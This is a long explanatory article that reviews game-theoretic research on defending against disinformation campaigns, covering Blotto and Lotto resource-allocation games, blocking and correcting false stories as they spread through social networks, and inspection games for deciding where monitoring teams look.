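With equal budgets, the same formulas tell the defender to divide effort 80/20 between the 60 and the 40, for a loss of 36. Those are exactly the figures for a covered-or-not guard whose protection works half the time. The match isn't a coincidence. If the defender is no stronger than the attacker and spends a fraction α of the budget on a channel of size w, the expected harm from an attack there is

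w × (1 − α × X/(2Y))

This is also the harm on a channel that a guard covers with probability α, if protection works X/(2Y) of the time. The covered-or-not model can therefore handle graded effort when the attacker uses one channel at a time, but the effectiveness of protection then depends on the attacker's budget and halves when that budget doubles.

The choice of model depends on whether more posts would make the defence less effective. The covered-or-not model fits a filter that recognises a known video, because the filter removes the ten-thousandth copy as easily as the first. It also fits labels that a platform attaches automatically. The Blotto model fits better for human reviewers, who fall behind when the number of posts doubles, and for counter-messages, which have to compete with the false story for the same people's attention. It also suits the fact-checkers whom Matryoshka's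 operators flood with messages.

### Two models of propaganda battles

In Podlipskaia's *Blotto Game in a Propaganda Battle* (2022), the battlefields are topics instead of channels. Two parties, Left and Right, divide their broadcasting between two topics. Each person sides with one party on each topic, and when someone has split views, the more prominent topic counts for more. Broadcasting on a topic wins people over, with diminishing returns, and makes that topic more prominent, whichever party does it. Supporters then campaign among the people they talk to.

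Podlipskaia reports one experiment in detail. Left has five units of broadcasting and Right has six, and the parties start with equal support. Each party splits whole units between two topics, so there are 6 × 7 = 42 combinations, and a simulation gives Right's final support for each. Right's support can be as low as 51.7% if it divides its units evenly, but is at least 57.4% if it puts all six on the first topic. From this and other experiments, Podlipskaia concludes that the best strategies put nearly all the units on one topic.

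Podlipskaia also reports a saddle point, which is a pair of fixed choices that neither party would want to change, but the printed results don't contain one. With a fixed choice, Right can guarantee itself at most 57.4% support, while Left can cap Right's support no lower than 58.0%. Solving the results as a zero-sum game gives mixed strategies. Right puts everything on the first topic about 52% of the time and everything on the second otherwise. Left puts one unit on the first topic and four on the second about 81% of the time, and reverses the split otherwise. Right's expected support is then about 57.7%. The advice to concentrate holds up, but each party should also keep its choice of topic unpredictable.

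Concentrating effort is probably worthwhile, despite the diminishing returns, because a party that broadcasts heavily on a topic also makes people care more about it. This could be a problem for a defender who publishes corrections, because in a model like this one, answering a false story about a candidate's health also keeps that topic on the agenda.

Jerome (2025), in *Combining Blotto Networks and Voter Models to Simulate Voter Behavior*, replaces each battlefield with a network of red and blue voters. In each round, voters switch colour if enough of their neighbours have the other colour. The share required starts at 50% and rises by a twentieth each round, so that voters become harder to move as election day approaches. The player who spends more on a network gets a bonus there, because that player's colour counts for more when voters look at their neighbours. (The printed formula for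 the bonus always gives a multiplier below 1, which would penalise the winner, so anyone reusing the model should check it against the published code.)

To find out which networks are worth spending money on, Jerome simulated 2,000 of them without any spending. Each had 300 voters, with between 45% and 55% blue at the start. Dense networks with little clustering settled fastest. The colour of the best-connected voter matched the final colour only about 56% of the time, but the majority colour among the ten best-connected voters matched it 74% of the time. Jerome suggests that money is wasted on networks that never settle, and on those that will end up the same colour whatever anyone spends.

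So far, that idea is more useful for describing the problem than for deciding how to spend. Jerome concedes that the project found no effective strategy. A strategy that favoured quick-settling networks beat or tied with random spending, depending on the networks. A second strategy, designed to outbid it on the networks the first one favoured, nearly always tied with it.

### Trading information for strength

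A defender who can't match the attacker's budget may be able to find out where the attacker is spending. Brethouwer and colleagues study a single channel on which the defender sees the attacker's effort with probability u before committing any of its own. Having seen it, the defender should either match it exactly, which is enough to win because ties go to the defender, or spend nothing. A defender with the smaller budget keeps this share of the channel's value:

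(u + X/Y) / 2, if u is at most X/Y

X/Y, if u is larger

With one unit against two, the defender keeps 25% with no information, 37.5% after seeing a quarter of the attacks and 50% after seeing half of them. Seeing more than half adds nothing, because the defender is already spending its whole budget matching attacks it has seen. In this example, seeing half of the attacks helps as much as doubling the budget without any information, which would also raise the share to 50%.

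Brethouwer and colleagues also ask how to divide money between strength and information. If seeing every attack would cost less than matching the attacker's average effort, the defender should buy both, even on a small budget. If it would cost more, the defender should buy strength first and add information only when the budget is large. This assumes that the defender can respond before the message does its harm, so figures on the attacker's advertising that arrive a week late wouldn't help.

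Knowing which channels matter can be worth even more. In the Lotto game that Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues analyse, one of three channels is more valuable than the others, and only one side knows which. Suppose all the persuadable people are on that channel and only the defender knows which one it is. An attacker with two units has to spread them over all three channels, so the defender's one unit faces only two thirds of a unit on the valuable channel. The defender keeps 67% of the value instead of 25%. With equal budgets, a side could give up as much as two thirds of its budget for this knowledge and be no worse off. The advantage shrinks as the channels become more alike. In their version with two channels and a hard budget limit, the weaker side never gets more than half of the value, however well informed it is.

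What the attacker knows can also hurt the defender. Paarporn and Marden's survey covers a defender who commits some effort in advance, where the attacker can see it. In the 60/40 example, a defender who commits none of the unit in advance keeps 25 people, one who commits half keeps about 17, and one who commits all of it keeps none. Uncertainty about budget size seems to matter less. *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021) found that drawing one side's budget at random brings no benefit over a comparable game in which both budgets are known.

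### Does the larger effort really win everyone?

In these games, an attacker who spends 1.01 against the defender's 1 takes all 60 people on the larger channel, and one who spends 0.99 takes nobody. Persuasion rarely works like that. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto game* (Valles and Beaglehole, 2024) raises the same objection about elections, where the candidate who spends more in a state doesn't always win it.

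The most common alternative is a proportional rule. If the defender spends x on a channel and the attacker spends y, the defender keeps x/(x + y) of the channel's value. This fraction can also represent the defender's chance of keeping the whole channel, which gives the same average. Vu and colleagues trace this version of the game to work by Friedman in 1958 and give advertising as an example, since two firms' sales in a market may depend on their shares of the spending there.

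Under the proportional rule, neither side needs to randomise. Both should simply spend in proportion to each channel's value. The defender puts 0.6 and 0.4 on the two channels, the attacker puts 1.2 and 0.8, and the defender keeps a third of each channel, or 33 people in all. At that point, a little extra effort by the defender saves people at the following rates:

larger channel: 60 × 1.2 / 1.8² = 22.2 per unit

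smaller channel: 40 × 0.8 / 1.2² = 22.2 per unit

The next bit of effort would have the same effect on every channel, so neither the defender nor the attacker can gain by moving effort between channels. Varying the defender's amounts at random would waste effort, because each extra bit on a channel protects fewer people than the one before.

The table shows how many of the 100 people each plan keeps against the attacker's best response:

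| Defender's plan | If the larger effort takes all | If the split is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 every time | 0 | 33 |
| The Lotto lottery | 25 | 22.5 |

Both plans spend the same amount on average. The rule for winning affects only whether the defender should vary the amounts. A defender who doesn't know which rule is closer to the truth risks less with the lottery. It gives up about 11 people if the split is proportional, while the fixed plan gives up 25 if the larger effort takes all.

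A common form of intermediate rule replaces x/(x + y) with x^r/(x^r + y^r), where a larger r makes the outcome depend more sharply on who spends more. With r = 2 and the same attacker, a defender who still splits the unit 0.6 and 0.4 saves 20 people, while one who puts the whole unit on the larger channel saves 24.6. A weak defender therefore has reason to concentrate effort even when the rule is well short of all-or-nothing.

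Valles and Beaglehole use an algorithm that works with any winning rule. Like Follow the Perturbed Leader, it is a no-regret method, but it gives each possible allocation a weight and, after each round, lowers the weights of those that would have done badly. It uses a shortcut to avoid listing every allocation. They try it with the all-or-nothing rule, the proportional rule and an electoral rule. Under the electoral rule, undecided voters divide roughly in proportion to spending, and the majority decides who wins the state.

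When both sides play well, spending that is proportional to value on average is often close to optimal under all three rules. Valles and Beaglehole also computed the best responses to what the Democratic and Republican campaigns actually spent in the 2008 and 2020 presidential elections. Those responses concentrated spending on some states, which greatly reduced the chance of winning others. But a campaign that spent this way would do well only while its opponent kept to its old spending pattern.

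Under the proportional rule, the attacker still wins over everyone on an undefended channel with a single post, just as under the all-or-nothing rule. Wilder and Vorobeychik's election game is more realistic here, because each message has only a limited chance of persuading each voter. One remedy within the Blotto family is to give the defender a head start on each channel, which the attacker has to overcome. The head start could represent the audience's existing scepticism. In the 60/40 example, a head start worth one unit, divided across the channels in proportion to their value, raises the number of people the defender keeps from 25 to 46, by the formula in Paarporn and Marden's survey.

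These rules also all score each channel separately, which makes sense only if a story that gets through on one channel stays there. If a story that gets through on any channel reaches everyone, the defender has to hold every channel. The survey gives the chance of doing so as X/(2nY) for a defender with n channels and less than n times the attacker's budget. A defender with half the attacker's budget has a 12.5% chance with two channels and a 2.5% chance with ten. The attacker's best plan is to put everything into one channel chosen at random, while the defender has to put the same amount into each channel.

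## What if the message spreads from person to person?

Wilder and Vorobeychik's election game has links only between channels and voters, so a voter who believes a false story never passes it on. On social platforms, people repost stories, and a channel may be only the place where a story enters. An attacker who reaches ten well-placed people could then do more harm than one who reaches a thousand people who don't share the story.

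When a message spreads from person to person, modellers replace the list of channels with a network. Each node is a person or an account, and each link is a route for passing the message from one to another. The attacker starts the message at a few nodes, the *seeds*, and the harm is the expected number of people who come to believe it.

### The independent cascade model

The most common rule for how a message spreads is the *independent cascade*. When someone takes up the message, they get one chance to pass it along each of their links. Each link has its own probability of success, which doesn't depend on what happens on the others. People who take up the message keep it, and the process stops after a round in which nobody new takes it up.

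In a small example adapted from Chen and Wang (2026), *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*, an attacker's account has two followers, Ana and Ben, and each takes up its message with probability 0.5. Either would certainly pass it to Cara, who would certainly pass it to Dan. Cara misses the message only if both Ana and Ben do, so she takes it up with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and so does Dan. The expected harm is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 people.

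Nobody knows a fast way to do this sum exactly in a large network, so programs simulate the spread thousands of times and average the results. A program can also toss the coins for all the links in advance and delete the links that fail. The message then reaches everyone connected to a seed by a path of surviving links. Many of the algorithms below work on samples of these thinned-out networks.

### Blocking people and spreading corrections

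A platform can block a node by suspending the account, which also removes its links. Blocking Cara lowers the harm from 2.5 to 1. Blocking Ana lowers it only to 1.5, because the message can still spread through Ben, but blocking both Ana and Ben lowers it to zero. The first of those two suspensions saves 1 person and the second saves 1.5, so blocking can have increasing returns, as filtering did when audiences overlapped. A greedy defender with two suspensions would block Cara first and then Ana or Ben, leaving a harm of 0.5 instead of zero.

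The defender can also give a correction to chosen people and let it compete with the false message. Computer scientists call this problem *influence blocking*. Suppose the links between the four people run both ways, people keep whichever message arrives first, and a coin toss settles ties. If Cara gets the correction when the attack begins, she passes it to Dan and also back to Ana and Ben, who may hear both messages at once. Ana and Ben each believe the false one with probability 0.25, and the harm is 0.5. This is half the harm that remains after suspending Cara, because the correction also spreads to Ana and Ben.

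In 2011, Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi studied how a defender should choose the people who start spreading a correction. *Reverse Prevention Sampling for Misinformation Mitigation in Social Networks* (2018) explains that finding the best group is NP-hard even if everyone who hears the correction accepts it. But if both messages have the same chance of passing along each link, adding people to the group brings diminishing returns. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds whoever would save the most additional people from the misinformation, then saves at least 63% as many as the best group would.

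### When both sides choose where to start

Budak and colleagues took the attacker's seeds as given. Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe (2012), in *Security Games for Controlling Contagion*, modeled influence blocking as a game where each side chooses seeds without seeing the other's choice. Their main example is the contest for the support of local leaders in Afghanistan. The longer journal version, *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* (Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014), suggests political campaigns and anti-vaccination propaganda as other applications of the model.

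If both sides pick the same leader, a coin toss decides who wins that leader over. The two messages then spread simultaneously by an independent cascade, and if both reach someone at the same moment, another coin toss decides which one that person adopts. The attacker's payoff is the expected number of leaders it wins, and the defender loses the same amount.

Suppose the network has two separate groups, one of 60 people and one of 40. Everyone in a group is linked to its one leader, messages always get through, and each side picks one person. Both sides will pick leaders. When they pick the same one, the defender wins the whole group half the time. This is the earlier two-channel game in which protection works half the time, so the solution is the same. The defender should pick the leader of the larger group 80% of the time, and the attacker wins 36 people on average.

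Real networks are harder because groups overlap and messages often fail to get through. With 1,000 people and 50 seeds, each side has about 10⁸⁵ pure strategies, and estimating the payoff for a single pair of them takes thousands of simulations. Tsai and colleagues therefore use double oracle, the method that Yin and colleagues used for polling places. An *oracle* here is a routine that finds a best response. The earlier game with channels of 60, 40 and 20 people, one team and perfect protection shows how the method proceeds:

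1. Start with one strategy for each side. Say the defender guards the 60 channel and the attacker uses it, so the harm is zero.
2. Ask each oracle for a best response. The attacker's is to use the 40 channel, which joins the attacker's list. The defender's is to stay put.
3. Solve the enlarged game. The attacker now uses the 40 channel every time, so the defender's oracle proposes guarding it, and that joins the defender's list.
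4. Solve again. With two strategies each, the solution is the 60/40 guard with a harm of 24.
5. Ask the oracles once more. The 20 channel would give the attacker only 20, and guarding it would save nobody. Neither side can improve, so the method stops.

The result is an equilibrium of the full game, even though the method never added the 20 channel to either list. In large games this can save nearly all the work, although nobody has proved a useful limit on the number of rounds.

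### Four oracles and what they guarantee

The quality of the method's results depends on its oracles, and Tsai and colleagues built four kinds. The exact oracle tries every possible set of seeds. The greedy oracle adds one seed at a time, using simulations to estimate how much each would help. The third, LSMI, is also greedy but replaces the simulations with a rough calculation that ignores any path with less than a 0.1% chance of carrying the message and counts only the shortest path from each seed to each person. The fourth ranks people by PageRank, a score originally designed for web pages. The attacker takes the people with the highest scores, and the defender takes the highest-scoring neighbours of the attacker's seeds.

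The table shows roughly how large a network each combination could handle in 20 minutes. The test networks were scale-free, meaning a few people have very many links and most have few.

| Defender's oracle | Attacker's oracle | People | Seeds per side | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 | Equilibrium, apart from simulation error |
| Greedy | Exact | 20 | 3 | At least 63% of the best result |
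| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 | None |
| LSMI | LSMI | 450 | 20 | None |
| LSMI | PageRank | 700 | 20 | None |
| PageRank | PageRank | Over 1,000 | 20 | None |

Tsai and colleagues state the 63% guarantee for the defender's payoff, but that payoff is negative, so 63% of the optimum would be better than the optimum, which is impossible. The proof does work for the number of people the defender keeps from the attacker, but a defender who does nothing might already meet that guarantee, as with EQUATOR. So there is a weak guarantee for networks of up to about 20 people and none for larger ones.

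### What the experiments found

The Afghan network, from a master's thesis by Hung, has 73 leaders in one district. Seven village areas surround a cluster of district leaders, and people in each group are linked to nearly everyone else in it. All the oracles did about equally well on this network. The PageRank defender mostly picked two well-connected district leaders and someone in the most populous village. The LSMI defender targeted the attacker's likely seeds, because an even chance of cancelling a seed was worth slightly more than surrounding it. The attacker also used a leader far from the most populous village, which suggests that the distance between seeds matters as well as how many links they have.

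When messages seldom passed from one leader to another, the LSMI defender randomised over many more people. The attacker's seeds then account for most of the harm, and the problem resembles guarding separate channels.

On scale-free networks, a defender whose oracle used PageRank did noticeably worse than one whose oracle used LSMI. Pairing an LSMI defender with a PageRank attacker gave nearly the best results in much less time. In networks of 80 to 240 people, with ten seeds on each side, every heuristic combination improved the defender's result by at least 30–40% compared with no defence.

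For networks of more than about 20 people, however, the exact oracle was too slow, so Tsai and colleagues could test the defence only against a greedy attacker. An attacker who found better seeds would do more harm than the experiments show, but the researchers think this is unlikely because the attacker's problem is so hard.

### When the defender is unsure of the network

An outsider probably knows less than local people about who listens to whom. In *Bayesian Security Games for Controlling Contagion*, Tsai, Qian and colleagues (2013) give the attacker the local advantage of knowing the real network, while the defender has only a list of possible networks with a probability for each. Wilder and Vorobeychik later treated voters' preferences in the same way.

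With just 20 uncertain links, the list of possible networks has about a million entries. Tsai and colleagues tried a crude shortcut. They drew a few networks at random from the list, solved the game as if only those existed, and used the resulting defence. They tested this in more than 200 settings, on synthetic networks of 20 to 40 people and real networks of 80 to 100 people from Indian villages. In some settings the defender was unsure about particular links, and in others about who the most influential person was. Two to five sampled networks were usually enough for a nearly optimal defence.

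The shortcut seems to work because the best defences for the different networks share a core of people, and it fails when they don't. Tsai and colleagues describe a case with equal communities in which each possible network has a different key influencer, and the best plan for one network is the worst for all the others. A defender who sampled three of 40 such networks would usually prepare for the wrong influencer, and the loss from ignoring uncertainty can be arbitrarily large.

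The experiments are reassuring about small gaps in the defender's knowledge. In most of them, the defender knew most of the network and was unsure about a limited number of links, so they provide less evidence about a defender who has to guess most of the network.

### Blocking accounts before the attack

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks*, study a defender who blocks up to k_D nodes before the attacker picks up to k_A seeds. The attacker sees which nodes are gone, so a lottery would not help the defender, as with a guard whom the attacker can see. Write G(S_D) for the network that remains after the defender blocks the set S_D, and σ for the expected spread from the attacker's seeds S_A. The defender looks for

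min over S_D of [ max over S_A of σ(S_A | G(S_D)) ]

The defender faces a two-level problem, because evaluating any one defence requires first finding the attacker's best response to it. Choosing the best seeds, the people who receive the message first, is NP-hard, and even computing how far the message spreads from given seeds is intractable.

Jia and colleagues approximate the spread with a much simpler measure, *node domination*, which is the number of people who are either seeds or direct neighbours of a seed. This assumes that every seed passes the message to all its neighbours and that it goes no further. They acknowledge that the approximation has no formal justification and rely on experiments to support it.

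Choosing seeds by domination can mislead because it counts only an account and its direct followers. Suppose one account has five followers who have no followers of their own, and another has two followers with 50 each. By domination, the first account reaches six people, including itself, and the second reaches three. But if a message crosses each link half the time, the first reaches 3.5 people on average and the second reaches 27. The first is the better seed only when a message crosses each link less than 3% of the time.

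With domination in place, Jia and colleagues can solve the problem exactly by *constraint generation*:

1. Start with a short list of attacks.
2. Find the defence that does best against the attacks on the list. Its worst result on the list is a lower bound on the harm, because the real attacker has more options.
3. Compute the attacker's best response to that defence. This gives an upper bound, because the defender can always settle for this defence.
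4. Add the new attack to the list and repeat until the bounds meet.

This method resembles double oracle, except that the defender commits to one visible set, so there are no mixed strategies. The answer is exact for domination but is not guaranteed to hold for a real cascade. The method is also slow, and the tests cover at most 65 nodes, with five blocks and five seeds.

Jia and colleagues let the attacker split seeds into fractions, such as half a seed on each of two people. The attacker's problem then becomes a linear program. Every linear maximisation problem has a corresponding minimisation problem, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Substituting the dual turns the defender's problem, minimising the attacker's maximum, into a single minimisation that standard software can solve. An attacker with fractional seeds can do everything a real attacker can, so the computed harm is an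 upper bound. On two real networks, splitting seeds raised the attacker's best result by at most 0.26%. On small random networks, the defences came close to the exact ones and took far less time to compute.

For networks of thousands of people, they add a shortcut that considers blocking only the people with the most links, though it is not guaranteed to find the best set. The next table shows its effect on a network of 1,858 users of the website Hamsterster, where the defender blocks 400 people and the attacker picks 30 seeds. The last column gives results from a simulated cascade in which each link has a 40% chance of passing the message on.

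| Candidates for blocking | Running time | Harm by domination | Harm in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7 seconds | 210 | 189 |
| 500 | 13 seconds | 194 | 154 |
| 600 | 131 seconds | 164 | 138 |
| 639 | 589 seconds | 155 | 133 |

With 400 candidates and 400 blocks, the program blocks every candidate, so the first row shows the effect of suspending the 400 best-connected users. Increasing the number of candidates to 639 lowers the harm by 26% under domination and by 29% in the cascade. The program optimises only for domination, so the improvement in the cascade is good evidence that domination works as a stand-in for the cascade on this network.

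But the defender in this table suspends more than a fifth of all users. No platform would do that to contain a rumour, and the table doesn't show how much the optimisation would gain with a budget of 20. On the real networks, Jia and colleagues compare their method only with blocking the best-connected people, and their method generally does better. On synthetic networks that grow by attaching newcomers to popular members, ranking people by their connections does about as well as the optimisation. A defender could reasonably start with that simple rule.

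Two other studies treat nearly the same game under the *linear threshold* model, in which each link has a weight and each person has a random threshold. People take up the message once the combined weight of their links to neighbours who believe it exceeds their threshold. *Minimizing the misinformation spread in social networks* (Tanınmış, Aras and colleagues, 2020) proposes heuristics. *Improved x-space Algorithm for Min-Max Bilevel Problems* (Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel, 2020) solves the game exactly, but only for a fixed sample of spreading scenarios. Its algorithm keeps a list of attack plans and looks for a set of people to protect, within budget, that disrupts them all. A plan counts as disrupted if anyone it would reach is protected. The algorithm then adds the attacker's best reply to the list. Once no set within budget disrupts every plan, the best defence found so far is optimal,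 because any other would leave intact a plan that does at least as much harm as the attacker can do against that defence. This method accounts for later steps of the spread, which domination ignores.

### Faster blocking with known seeds

Most work on blocking since 2023 takes the attacker's seeds as given. The defender then has a single-level problem, which researchers have made very fast to solve.

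Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies*, note that older methods needed more than three days on a network of about 7,000 people because they tested each candidate for suspension separately. Their method samples versions of the network with some links randomly removed. In each version, it finds the people whom suspending a given person would protect, which are those the message can reach only through that person. A structure called a dominator tree identifies these people for all candidates in nearly one pass, which makes the method more than a thousand times faster.

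Under the linear threshold model, their greedy algorithm is guaranteed to save nearly 63% as many people as the best set of blocks. The guarantee holds because one can simulate that model by giving each person at most one working link from a neighbour, so the message has only one route to each person and a single block anywhere on that route stops it. In an independent cascade, the message may have several routes to a person, as it did through Ana and Ben, and the guarantee no longer holds. For independent cascades, Xie and colleagues offer a heuristic that starts by blocking direct followers of the seeds and then swaps in better candidates. In the example, it would start with Ana and Ben, who are the best pair to block.

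Chen and Wang's method is faster again. On a network of 1.13 million YouTube users with ten seeds, it chose 100 accounts to block in 2.3 seconds, while the fastest competing method that finished took over 22 minutes. Blocking those accounts cut the estimated spread by 44%, from about 80,900 people to 45,100. The method still has no worst-case guarantee for independent cascades, but it checks each plan using fresh samples. In every experiment, this check showed, with a very small chance of error, that the plan saved at least 60% as many people as the best possible plan would.

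These results depend on the attacker keeping the same seeds. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, on a file-sharing network of 6,301 nodes, the ten seeds could pass the message directly to only 96 others, so a defender with 100 blocks could block all 96 and stop the spread completely. An attacker who saw this would start somewhere else, and the blocks might do very little, which is also the problem with always guarding the same channel.

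*Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies where to start a correction when only the spread before a deadline counts. Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, it also assumes known seeds and doesn't let the attacker respond. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) also assumes known seeds, but studies which people to warn before they meet a false story. It includes blocking as a special case, in which the warning always works and the people who receive it pass on neither the story nor the correction.

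A defender can reasonably assume the seeds are known once a platform has identified the accounts behind a campaign and needs to contain what they have already posted. Before that, the defender has to find the campaign, perhaps by placing monitors, or plan for an attacker who can choose new seeds.

### Does the defender know enough about the network?

All these methods need a map of the network and the probability that a message spreads along each link. A platform has its own follower lists, but fact-checkers and election authorities usually don't, and even a full list of followers doesn't show who persuaded whom. The data that platforms release often hide which user passed a message to which. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares analyses of Twitter and Bluesky data with and without reconstructing those steps, and finds that skipping the reconstruction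 greatly changes which users look influential. Different ways of reconstructing the steps also gave substantially different results on more than 40,000 cascades of news stories on Twitter, so the way a defender prepares the data could lead it to protect the wrong people.

The probabilities are even less certain. Only one of Chen and Wang's eight networks came with probabilities learned from records of users' behaviour. For the other seven, they followed the common convention of setting each probability to one divided by the number of incoming links, so someone who follows 100 accounts has a 1% chance of taking up a story from each of them. Tsai and colleagues mostly used an average of 0.3. These values are good enough for comparing algorithms, but a defender can't use them to estimate how much harm a particular suspension would prevent.

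Small errors in the estimated probability that a message spreads from one person to the next can change which seed is best for the attacker. *Robust Influence Maximization for Hyperparametric Models* (2019) gives the example of a chain of 100 people, the last of whom has 1,000 followers. If every link always works, starting with the first person reaches 1,100 people and starting with the last reaches 1,001. If each link works 99% of the time, the last person becomes the better seed, reaching 991 people on average, while the first reaches only about 430.

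Real networks are less fragile than this chain, but the problem remains. *Stability of Influence Maximization* (2015) found that when the probabilities may be off by about 20%, the uncertainty in the predicted spread can outweigh the prediction itself. In *Robust Influence Maximization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) similarly found that probabilities learned from data can be too imprecise to ensure a good result in the worst case. They suggest gathering more data on the links that matter most for the decision.

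This seems to conflict with the finding that two to five sampled networks are enough. Tsai and colleagues suggest that games are more robust than the one-sided problem of choosing seeds. This is plausible, because a defender who randomises over a core of important people doesn't need to rank them exactly. But their networks had at most 100 people, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to a platform with millions of users and invented probabilities. Until then, a defender could run the chosen algorithm on several plausible versions of the network and give priority to the people who appear in most of the results.

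The models also assume the network is fixed, but an attacker can add to it. Suspending one of Matryoshka's disposable accounts after it has posted barely hinders the operators, and a map of existing links won't include the accounts they open later.

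## Where should monitoring go when the campaign tries to stay hidden?

A filter works only on the channel where the defender puts it. A monitor changes nothing by itself, but if it finds a campaign, the defender can remove or expose the whole campaign, including the parts on unmonitored channels. Each channel the attacker adds therefore brings more readers but also another chance of discovery.

Suppose ten chat groups have 100 persuadable members each, and the defender covers two groups at random. If the defender can only filter, the attacker posts in all ten and persuades the 800 people in the other eight. Now suppose the defender monitors the two groups, and spotting the campaign in either one leads to its removal everywhere before it persuades anyone. An attacker who posts in j groups escapes notice with probability (10 − j)(9 − j)/90:

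| Groups the attacker uses | Chance of escaping notice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 62% | 124 |
| 3 | 47% | 140 |
| 4 | 33% | 133 |
| 5 | 22% | 111 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker does best with three groups, and the harm is 140 instead of 800. But this result depends on removing the story quickly. If the story persuades half of each audience before it comes down, the attacker posts in all ten groups, accepts discovery and persuades 500 people. Hiding stops being worthwhile once the story persuades more than about 18% of its audience before removal.

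### Inspection games

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources monitors an inspectee who is tempted to break a rule. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as reliably and as early as possible (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). These games come from arms control, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists tax audits and fare evasion among their other uses.

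Here is a small case of von Stengel's game, with a monitoring team as the inspector. The team can check a platform in only one of the two weeks before an election. The attacker wants to run one campaign, which would persuade 60 people if the team missed it, and can see whether the team used its check in the first week. A check always catches a running campaign. Getting caught costs the attacker b times what success would have brought, for instance in lost accounts and web domains. With b = 1, the defender's losses from the choices in the first week are:

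| | Attacker waits | Attacker runs the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Team checks | 60 | −60 |
| Team saves its check | 0 | 60 |

If the team uses its check while the attacker waits, the attacker is free to strike in the second week, and the loss is 60. If the team saves its check, it will certainly use it in the second week, so an attacker who waited will not strike at all.

Let p be the probability of a check in the first week. The team's best p makes both columns equally costly:

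60p = 60(1 − p) − 60p

p = 1/3

The expected loss is 20. For other penalties, the same steps give p = 1/(b + 2) and a loss of 60/(b + 2). The loss is 30 if the attacker faces no penalty for getting caught, and 10 if the penalty is four times the value of success. With a heavier penalty, the team should check less often in the first week, because a small risk of getting caught is enough to deter the attacker and an unused check still protects the second week.

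For Matryoshka's disposable accounts, b is probably close to zero. Doppelgänger's operators, who held domains in reserve for 17 months, had more to lose from early discovery.

The table counts the attacker's penalty as a gain for the defender, so a defender who cares only about persuaded voters would replace the −60 with 0. With that change, if the team can't commit to a probability of monitoring in the first week, the attacker strikes that week half the time, and the average harm is 30. If the team can credibly announce a probability just above one third, the attacker waits, and the average harm falls to about 20. Von Stengel proves more generally that when an inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

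He also solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. With ten weeks, three checks and one intended campaign, the expected loss is 70% of the campaign's full harm if getting caught carries no penalty, and 48% if b = 1. The team's best probability of checking in any week depends on the penalty and on how many weeks and checks are left, but not on how many earlier campaigns got through, which is useful because a monitoring team rarely knows what it has missed. The model fits less well where it ends the game at the first capture, since an operator who loses some accounts can open others.

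### Detectors that watch several places

The team above had one platform to check, but the defender in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) must also decide where to look. The paper models gas and water networks, where a detector at one junction can sense leaks in several nearby pipes. Against disinformation, the detector could be an analyst who reads German and can follow several German-language channels at once.

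The defender has b₁ detectors and positions them at random. The attacker chooses which pipes to damage, and the defender wants to detect as many of the attacks as possible. Two numbers describe how hard the network is to watch:

- n* is the smallest number of detectors that could watch everything at once. A set of positions that does this is a *set cover*.
- m* is the largest number of pipes of which no single detector can watch two. Such a group of pipes is a *set packing*.

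Suppose there are five channels, A to E, and an analyst can watch any one of five pairs: AB, BC, CD, DE or EA. Covering all five channels takes three postings, for example AB, CD and EA, so n* = 3. If the defender has one analyst and picks one of those three postings at random, every channel has at least a one-in-three chance of being watched.

No posting covers both A and C, and no three channels are all separate in this way, so m* = 2. An attacker who tosses a coin between A and C therefore faces at most a one-in-two chance of detection, whatever the defender does. The same reasoning gives Dahan and colleagues their general result. If the defender has too few detectors to watch everything and the attacker has fewer than m* attacks to make, the share of attacks that the defender detects at equilibrium lies between

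b₁/n* and b₁/m*

Here that means between 33% and 50%. The exact figure is 40%, which the defender achieves by using all five postings equally often. The schedule based on the set cover is simpler but achieves only 33%.

Finding the best cover and packing is NP-hard, but standard software can do it for networks of realistic size. In one example with 23 junctions and 34 pipes, n* is 4 and m* is 3. Three detectors are enough to detect 75% of attacks, because 3/n* is 75%, but two are too few, because 2/m* is only about 67%. In six of 13 water networks, n* and m* were equal, so the simple schedule was optimal. In the other seven, it lost at most 1.7% to 6.7% of the best detection rate, depending on the network. Solving the largest networks took about a minute.

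The equilibrium detection rate also stays the same for any number of attacks below m*, so the defender can plan without knowing the attacker's budget.

Dahan and colleagues count each attack separately. This makes sense for pipes, where finding one leak doesn't reveal the others, but finding one part of a coordinated campaign may reveal the rest. If the defender uses the five postings equally often, an attacker who uses only channel A faces a 40% chance of discovery. An attacker who uses both A and C still has 40% of its messages detected on average, but its chance of discovery rises to 80%. The pipeline model therefore understates the risk of using more channels when the defender can trace a campaign from one message to the next.

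### When some places are harder to watch

Detectors also miss campaigns, and they miss more on some channels than on others. Suppose one monitoring team covers two equally valuable channels. While it is watching, it spots 90% of campaigns on an open platform but only 30% on a closed messaging service. If the team watched only the open platform, the attacker would use the messaging service. To make both channels equally risky for the attacker, the team should spend a quarter of its time on the open platform and three quarters on the messaging service. An attack on either channel then has a 22.5% chance of being discovered.

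Better tools also help most where detection is weak. Increasing the detection rate on the messaging service from 30% to 60% would raise the overall chance of discovery to 36%, while perfect detection on the open platform would raise it only to 23%.

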